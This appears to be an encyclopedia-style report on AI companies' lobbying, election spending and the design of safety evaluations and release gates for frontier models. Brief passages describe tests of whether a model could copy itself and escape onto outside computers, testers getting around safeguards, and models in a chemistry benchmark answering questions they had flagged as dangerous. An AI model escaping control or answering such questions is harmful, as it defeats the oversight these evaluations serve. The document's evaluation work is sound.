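# Industry influence on AI policy and safety evaluations as conditions for releasing frontier models

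## What regulatory capture, safety evaluations and release gates are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in the United States and the European Union have repeatedly proposed that companies release such models only after safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies whose models would be tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have asked for some rules, tried to soften or stop others, and often lobbied against one another.

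Critics use "regulatory capture" to describe two nearly opposite outcomes that they fear. Large developers might win rules so costly that no newcomer can meet them, or rules so weak that any model can.

### Lobbying, influence and capture

According to the OECD's *Lobbying in the 21st Century*, laws usually define lobbying as a lobbyist's spoken or written communication meant to sway a public official on legislation or policy. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) has a wider definition, which covers any action aimed at officials, the media or the general public that promotes the actor's interests in a public decision or an election. Under this definition, a company that buys election advertisements to defeat a bill's sponsor is exercising influence, even if its staff never meet a legislator. The OECD treats such activity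 as legitimate because officials need data and perspectives they lack, but it objects to influence that is covert or misleading, or that leaves other groups without a hearing.

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for suspecting industry influence in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The industry gains the use of the state's power to coerce. Established firms would rather have the state keep newcomers out than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses only a little and has little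 reason to study the matter, while the industry gains a lot.

Much writing on technology still uses this form of the idea. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler to argue that laws written for particular technologies tend to entrench the biggest companies, and that general law on fraud, contract and injury is usually enough.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a policy outcome must go against the public interest and industry must have brought it about by influencing policymakers through particular mechanisms. The paper lists 15 mechanisms, including campaign donations and agenda-setting. Interviewees named agenda-setting most often. The outcome can be a barrier to entry, but also a weak or unenforced rule, an agency without funding, or a poor federal law that preempts (overrides) state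 law. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a legislature to adopt a good rule, or when it profits from a bad rule that legislators wrote without its help.

Showing that industry caused an outcome is hard, as Stigler's own evidence illustrates. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Stigler found stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short and trucks competed most closely with trains, which suggested that the railroads had influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report another explanation. Thinly populated states have long rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same limits.

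*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a high standard for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. For example, scholars long cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that Olney expected this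 to happen. Similarly, a leaked memo in which an AI company hopes to weaken a bill would not prove that the company had succeeded.

Another difficulty is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one might infer it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps when an agency has drifted from its mandate, but much less when the question is whether to pass a statute at all, as in many of the American disputes over frontier models. Wei and colleagues leave open which AI policies would count as captured, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for.

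Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak when industry influence has made a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They use the term "corrosive capture" when firms get rules loosened rather than tightened against their rivals. They think this term fits an agency that quietly loosens its rules more readily than a vote by elected legislators, who answer to the public at the next election. So an AI bill that a company has watered down may still be worth passing, and the company's influence may or may not count as capture.

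### How rules pick out a frontier model

"At or near the highest level of capability" is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers use a threshold, which is a level of computing power, spending, capability or risk at which a duty begins. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used that figure. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

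Compute is a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which governments would prefer to regulate directly. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, but they can calculate the compute beforehand. A high threshold also exempts small firms. Belfield expected only a few very rich companies to cross it, which lessens the worry about barriers to entry, though not for a firm that hopes to join them. The link between compute and capability is the weak point. Belfield assumes that ever larger training runs will keep driving progress, but if algorithms improve enough, a developer can reach a dangerous capability while staying under the threshold.

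### Evaluations, risk assessments and impact assessments

A safety evaluation can test, for example, whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Testers might set up computers with known security flaws, instruct the model to break in, and count its successes. They may switch off the model's safeguards first to measure its raw ability, or leave them on and try to get around them. The result describes how the model performed under the conditions of the test.

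A risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the model in use. It draws on the test results, but also on who will have access, how many of them want to attack something, what they could already do with existing tools, how fast defenders repair flaws, and how much a successful attack costs. A model with a given test score can pose a small risk if the company gives it to fifty vetted security teams, and a large one if anybody can download it.

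An impact assessment studies a system's effects on people and institutions. For the same model, researchers might examine the employment and pay of people who test network security. Those jobs could disappear even if no criminal ever used the model, and counting successful break-ins would not measure the job losses.

Real evaluations look much like the invented one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have beneficial or harmful uses, which the data company Scale AI unveiled in October 2026. It is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly. The models mostly answered even when they had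 identified a question as potentially dangerous. Estimating the probability of a chemical attack from these results would require a risk assessment.

Scale developed DualChem with CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations and notes that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. In autumn 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial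 intelligence", as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The US AI testing agency is small. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year and reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the agency's senior officials would move there.

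Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much funding. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It also tests models before release with the developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release.

### The parts of a release gate

A release gate is a rule that bars a company from releasing a model, or lets an authority block the release, unless the model passes a specified test or review. Drafters of such a rule must make six decisions, and a lobbyist can try to influence each one separately.

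1. Which models the rule covers. This is where the threshold comes in.
2. What the testers look for, such as skill at hacking or help with making a biological weapon.
3. The passing standard. It may be a score, a comparison with models already on the market, or a phrase like "acceptably safe" that somebody has to interpret.
4. Who tests: the developer, a contractor that the developer pays, a private body with a government license, or a public office like CAISI.
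5. Who decides whether the result is good enough. This need not be the tester.
6. What follows a failure. A ban is only one possibility. In Belfield's version of a release gate, the regulator could also demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before the company tries again.

An outsider can judge a testing regime only if these answers are public. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the metrics or a starting date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

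The four main policy options range from disclosure, the mildest, to licensing, the strictest. All four can cover the same models and dangers, but they differ in their remaining parts.

| Option | Who tests | Passing standard | Who decides on release | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Usually the developer | None | The developer | The developer reports it and may release the model anyway |
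| Voluntary review | Government or outside testers, by agreement | None that binds the developer | The developer | Advice, which the developer may ignore |
| Power to halt | The developer, outside testers or government | The law or the authority sets one | The developer, unless the authority steps in | The authority can block or withdraw the model |
| Licensing | The developer, outside testers or government | The law or the authority sets one | The authority | No release until the authority approves |

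Strictly speaking, only a power to halt and licensing are release gates. Under a power to halt, a model can be released unless the authority acts, whereas licensing requires the authority's approval first. An understaffed office would therefore let models through under a power to halt and delay them under licensing. Belfield also considers an earlier gate, at which regulators would approve the largest training runs before they begin, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

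A rule's place on this scale does not determine how demanding it is, since a licensing office with an easy test may never stop a release. A gate can set a low bar in three ways. Officials may learn little about the real risk from a passing result. The test may cover only a few harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and omit effects on jobs, rights, children or markets. Or the regulated companies may control the test or the standard for passing it. Any of these can happen without capture, because the science of testing is young and legislators may have their own reasons for a narrow rule, or may leave testing to companies because nobody else has the skill. Calling a low bar capture also requires showing that companies sought it and that their efforts helped bring it about.

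## How AI companies influence policy

A company that wants an easier or harder safety test can ask a legislator for it in a meeting. It can also try to influence the legislator's advisers, the research they read, or the election for the legislator's seat. US companies must publicly report what they spend on lobbying, and election committees must report their spending, but nobody has to report a conversation that changed an official's concerns.

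### Lobbying and drafting

Companies that employ federal lobbyists report to Congress every quarter on what they spent, which bills and policies they discussed, and which offices they contacted. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that payments for AI-related lobbying reached a record of almost $130 million in 2025.

Meta spent more on lobbying between July and September 2026 than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The totals for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the same quarter come from *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026). The Google figure is for the previous quarter and covers its parent company, Alphabet. It comes from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per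 Day* (Issue One, 2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying | Quarter of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September | Gold |
| Google (Alphabet) | $5.3 million | April–June | Issue One |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September | Infobae |

Meta's lobbying spending has barely changed. It spent $5.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The specialist AI developers started by spending much less. Anthropic spent only slightly more than $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025, and OpenAI first passed $1 million in a quarter in 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

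Published totals sometimes differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. The Google figure is also uncertain. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites a Financial Times figure for Google of only about $6.5 million for the whole first half of 2026, which would leave very little for January to March if both counts covered the same spending.

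These sums also pay for lobbying on other issues. In the third quarter, Anthropic's list included child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centers. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models and the oversight of AI safety. The departments OpenAI contacted included Commerce, which houses the federal model-testing agency. Its filing does not show whether it wanted harder or easier tests, or whether anyone agreed.

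Lobbyists can also offer officials draft wording. Issue One, which campaigns against the industry's influence, alleges that Meta tried to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill before the Senate, to give the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. The allegation would be much easier to judge with the text of the proposed clause. When a company's draft becomes public, it is some of the best evidence of influence, because anyone can compare it with the law that passed.

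### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials take up and which remedies they consider reasonable. In November 2025, an industry-funded group called Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal AI law that would override state laws, as Lau, Tolentino and Lennett reported in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). If the campaign works, legislators will spend more time on which government should write the rules and less on what a safety test should require.

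Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 of them named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Thirteen named advocacy, 10 named academic capture (influence over researchers), and nine named information management. Seven named media capture, and seven named "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people whose status impresses them. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others.

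Interviews are a good way to learn about channels that leave no written record, such as deference. But the numbers show how many people mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. They also reflect only one point in time. Election spending is not among the six channels the experts named most often, and Wei and colleagues published in October 2024, ten months before the industry's first big election committee appeared.

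In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. They checked the list against 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters stories to see which mechanisms came up most. They marked 249 instances in the 100 articles. The two most frequent categories were attempts to frame the debate and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the arguments that most often accompanied them.

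The paper states that it does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The count depends on what Reuters covers, so copyright lawsuits will appear far more often than private phone calls. The count also includes conduct that is not capture as Wei and colleagues use the term, since a company can break a privacy law without persuading anyone to change it.

### Expertise, research funding and hiring

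Governments need technical help, and the companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge about them. Some of that knowledge reaches officials through advisory posts. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have seats on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. These executives can give advice through the council, but their membership doesn't show that officials have followed it.

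Companies can also submit comments when an agency asks for them from the public. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the agency's decision. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698. After testing their method on documents they had annotated by hand, they used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited.

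Tran and colleagues found that business commenters supplied less evidence than others when comment length was held constant. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organizations accounted for over half of these self-citations. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

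The study covers what agencies received in public, so it would not include a private briefing. Citations are also only one kind of evidence, and a company that describes its own unpublished test results may tell an agency a great deal without citing anything.

Researchers have long disputed whether comments change rules at all, a debate that Tran and colleagues review. Early studies found little sign that businesses had outsized influence through comments, while later studies with more data found that they did. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love argues that agencies discuss comments, including many they reject, to build a record that will hold up in court. An agency's mention of a company's comment is therefore weak evidence that the company influenced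 the rule.

Research funding influences policy more slowly. Birhane and colleagues describe academics who draw large salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university's name, doctoral programs sponsored by the industry, and company funding for leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. The worry is that researchers will choose questions their sponsors prefer, and that officials will later read the resulting work. Sponsorship does not prove that this happened in any particular study, and FAccT, one of the conferences they list, published Birhane and colleagues' own criticism of the industry.

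AI companies gain contacts in government and knowledge of how it works by hiring former officials. For example, Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral. Showing that this influenced policy would require knowing what O asked for and how officials responded.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Election spending is newer to the industry and mostly goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

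The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), based on federal election records, puts the PAC's funding at $125 million. Critics and much of the press describe the PAC as opposed to regulation. Leading the Future (2025) describes its aim as a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" that would create jobs and protect users.

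Public First followed a few months later to counter Leading the Future and elect people who want stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). An associated group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by Scripps News' count, half of it from Anthropic itself. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

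Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future argued that the bill was part of a patchwork of uninformed state laws that would slow American progress and help China.

Bores lost the June 23, 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district to a fellow assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%. Sledge found from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, out of $50.7 million on all their primaries. Most of the money spent on the race supported Bores. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against, a total slightly higher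 than Sledge's.

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for the defeat, and with a margin of four points, $8 million in hostile advertising could have been decisive. But Lasher had other advantages. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) lists endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, as well as $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Israel was also a major issue in the race. And the AI money helped to raise Bores's profile as an advocate of regulation, so some of the hostile spending may have helped Bores. The vote count can't show how the primary would have gone without the advertisements.

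Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million in 2026 and planned to give another $25 million. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew the second gift. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

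| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent funders | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Dario Amodei; Anthropic (to an associated group, not for elections) |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41 | 10 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which published its story before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. The win counts are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and many of them had hardly any record on AI.

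Winning candidates do not always do what their donors hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who had come out in favor of state AI regulation by the time he won the governorship of Florida. Public First can more plausibly claim to have helped elect people who already agreed with it, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

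Campaign money might still influence policy if legislators drop a bill because they fear what happened to Bores could happen to them. That would be hard to detect, since there would be no vote to count. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. But opponents of regulation have an easier task than supporters, because a federal bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

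### Are safety rules a moat?

The fight between the two networks is hard to reconcile with any theory in which the industry wants one thing. One view, which applies Stigler's theory to AI, is that companies like Anthropic support safety rules because the cost of the rules keeps smaller competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

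Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from California's safety law, and had proposed an early version of the exemption. This is a good reply to the charge about startups, because a rule with such an exemption applies to Anthropic and its largest rivals but not to newcomers. It doesn't answer every version of the moat argument, however. A company near the threshold would face new costs on crossing it, and a rule can also favor one large company over another, if Anthropic already runs the required tests and a competitor would have to build them from scratch.

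Others think the main effort has gone into preventing rules. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the 2026 lobbying as an attempt to deter regulation and, just as much, to win government support for the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is too strong, because Public First outspent Leading the Future in the midterms, at least in the groups' own spending, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight.

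Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, disputes the moat theory more broadly, claiming that technology firms have rarely lobbied for such moats. Much of the record fits his claim. Leading the Future's donors, who include the president of one of the largest AI developers, paid to defeat the sponsor of a safety law that would bind mainly large developers. Meta set up two super PACs and pledged tens of millions of dollars to state candidates friendly to AI. The immunity clause that Issue One attributes to Meta would have removed a burden from the whole industry, including small firms. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried mainly about too little regulation.

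Technology companies have sometimes asked for rules that could keep competitors out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, which is about as close as AI policy has come to the airline regulator Stigler described. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told a House committee in March 2021 that internet platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had systems for removing unlawful content, which Facebook already had. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to Public First Action, which is a third example only if the rules Anthropic prefers would keep competitors out.

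Such attempts seem to have been rare, though they have occurred. Motives are much harder to determine from the record, because a company would ask for safety tests whether it sincerely feared its own technology or wanted to burden its rivals. The details of a request can help distinguish these motives, above all whether the company asks to exempt smaller firms and whether it accepts a test that its own models might fail.

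## The 2023 proposal to license frontier models and the companies' own release rules

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after the company released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results against stated thresholds, such as percentage scores on particular questions.

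Altman did not say what level of capability would require a license or what score a model would need on the safety tests. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing only for future systems much more powerful than those of 2023, so the plan would probably not have covered the products OpenAI was then selling. When Kennedy asked who was qualified to run such an agency, Altman offered to send names.

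Another witness, the cognitive scientist and industry critic Gary Marcus, proposed a review like the one for new drugs, in which a developer must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Such a review would cover more than whether a model had passed a list of danger tests. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with impact assessments for the riskiest. The industry was therefore already divided over licensing at the first hearing.

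Senators from both parties backed a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published by Understanding AI the same week, objected that Altman's plan was not ready to become law.

### From test results to a release decision

Two papers from that spring and summer filled in much of what Altman had left out. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, dealt with the testing. The 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their tests would look for dangerous capabilities, and also for signs that a model was inclined to use them. They proposed the following process:

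1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, the developer repeats the tests at intervals, and pauses or changes the training if the results are worrying enough.
3. Before release, the developer runs its own tests, gives outside researchers access to the model and brings in an independent auditor.
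4. The results feed a risk assessment, which the developer uses to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.
5. The developer releases the model to more people gradually, watches how they use it, and tests again before major updates.

The developer makes most of these decisions. But Shevlane and colleagues suggested that an auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. They also urged governments to make clear in regulation that companies should not deploy models posing extreme risks. They warned that tests would miss some dangers and that people might trust a passing result too much.

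They also left out "structural" risks, which depend on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. This made the proposed release conditions narrow from the start. The reason was technical, though many of the people who gave it worked for companies that the conditions would bind.

The second paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), dealt with the law. Seven of its 24 authors also worked on the first paper, and some of the 24 were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper included a note that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. OpenAI posted it on its website on July 6, 2023.

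Anderljung and colleagues wanted expert bodies to write safety standards, and regulators to get more information through reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. They considered three ways to enforce the standards: companies could voluntarily certify themselves, an authority could punish violations, or the government could require a license to deploy a frontier model widely. They thought self-certification was probably not enough. They also suggested that developing a model might require a license, since someone could steal it before its release. But they thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI work, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive.

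They gave an example of how an assessment could determine the release decision:

| Result of the risk assessment | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely, even if users later find ways to improve the model | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | Release it, monitor it closely for perhaps a year, and keep the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from high-risk parties |
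| Some uses pose a severe risk | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | Keep it back, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

This condition is more demanding than a minimum test score because it depends on a full risk assessment. But the paper gives no figure for how likely a disaster must be to count as a severe risk, so somebody has to decide. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, a point on which they agreed with critics who thought licensing was premature.

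The paper also mentioned 10²⁶ as a possible threshold, three months before President Biden's executive order adopted it. This is weak evidence of the companies' influence, because the figure was somewhat above the largest known training runs of the time, and officials who wanted to cover only the next generation of models could have chosen it on their own.

### Would licensing concentrate power?

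Four days after OpenAI posted the paper, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing could be more dangerous than the technology it was meant to control.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used for harm. Howard argues that a regulator who insists on a guarantee will have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. A few companies will still be able to retrain the full model, study it and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, these companies could become more powerful than any state. Criminals and rival governments will try to steal the models, which are easy to copy. Newcomers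 will need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and the board that grants permission will be an obvious target for regulatory capture.

Howard wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses instead, and to require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted powerful models to be open, so that many more people could work on defenses.

Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They thank Howard for feedback, and their paper lists centralized power and regulatory capture among the possible harms of their own proposal. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, wide access to low-risk models, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the companies they had regulated. In response to the idea of regulating uses, they argued that such rules work on hospitals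 and banks but that terrorists and hostile governments will ignore them. They added that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after putting them online.

The disagreement is partly about whether a dangerous capability is worse in the hands of a few companies or in everybody's. Howard's case is strongest where the remedies for concentrated power depend on a competent and independent government, because a captured licensing board would be neither. His case is weaker on catastrophic misuse, because he relies on legal liability, which does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or escape. He could reply that licensing would not stop such an attacker either if the models are easy to steal, but stealing a model is still harder than downloading one.

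### Promises and reports instead of licenses

Creating a licensing agency would have required an act of Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published an outline of a licensing law in September 2023, but Congress did not pass one. The federal government instead relied on promises from companies and, for a time, a reporting requirement.

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies joined later. One commitment was to red-team new models before release, which means having people deliberately try to make them fail or cause harm. The tests were to cover societal risks such as discrimination as well as biological weapons and hacking, so they were broader than the tests Altman had described. The commitments included no standard for passing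 the tests and no promise to hold back a model if a company found a serious problem.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required companies to report some information to the government. Belfield groups the requirements into four disclosure duties: notifying the government of frontier training runs, describing how models were protected from theft, reporting large data centers and certain foreign cloud computing jobs, and sharing safety test results. Writing in September 2024, Belfield thought these duties could be expanded step by step to require independent testing and then to set conditions for release.

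President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to revoke it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation. The revocation is therefore poor evidence of last-minute lobbying, though the industry could still have influenced the platform.

Altman's own public position had changed by then. In May 2025 he told the Senate that the United States needed sensible regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. This is good evidence that he had stopped pressing for strict conditions on releasing models. The licensing idea had stalled in Congress well before his testimony, however, so the change does not show that OpenAI defeated it.

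The promises became more specific at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this was stricter than any rule the US government had adopted, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own compliance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted four more signatories by December 2025, and twelve of the twenty had published a policy.

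### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Under such a framework, the company itself writes the standard, arranges the tests and decides whether to release the model.

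The company first identifies a way its model could contribute to a disaster, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then describes a capability threshold, the point at which the model would seriously increase that danger. Before release, testers try to find out whether the model has reached the threshold. They need to use prompts, tools and further training to bring out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards, for example by adding filters that block dangerous answers and protecting the model better against theft. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company should delay the release.

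The table shows versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| Framework | A weapons threshold | Other dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Automated AI research, cyber operations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
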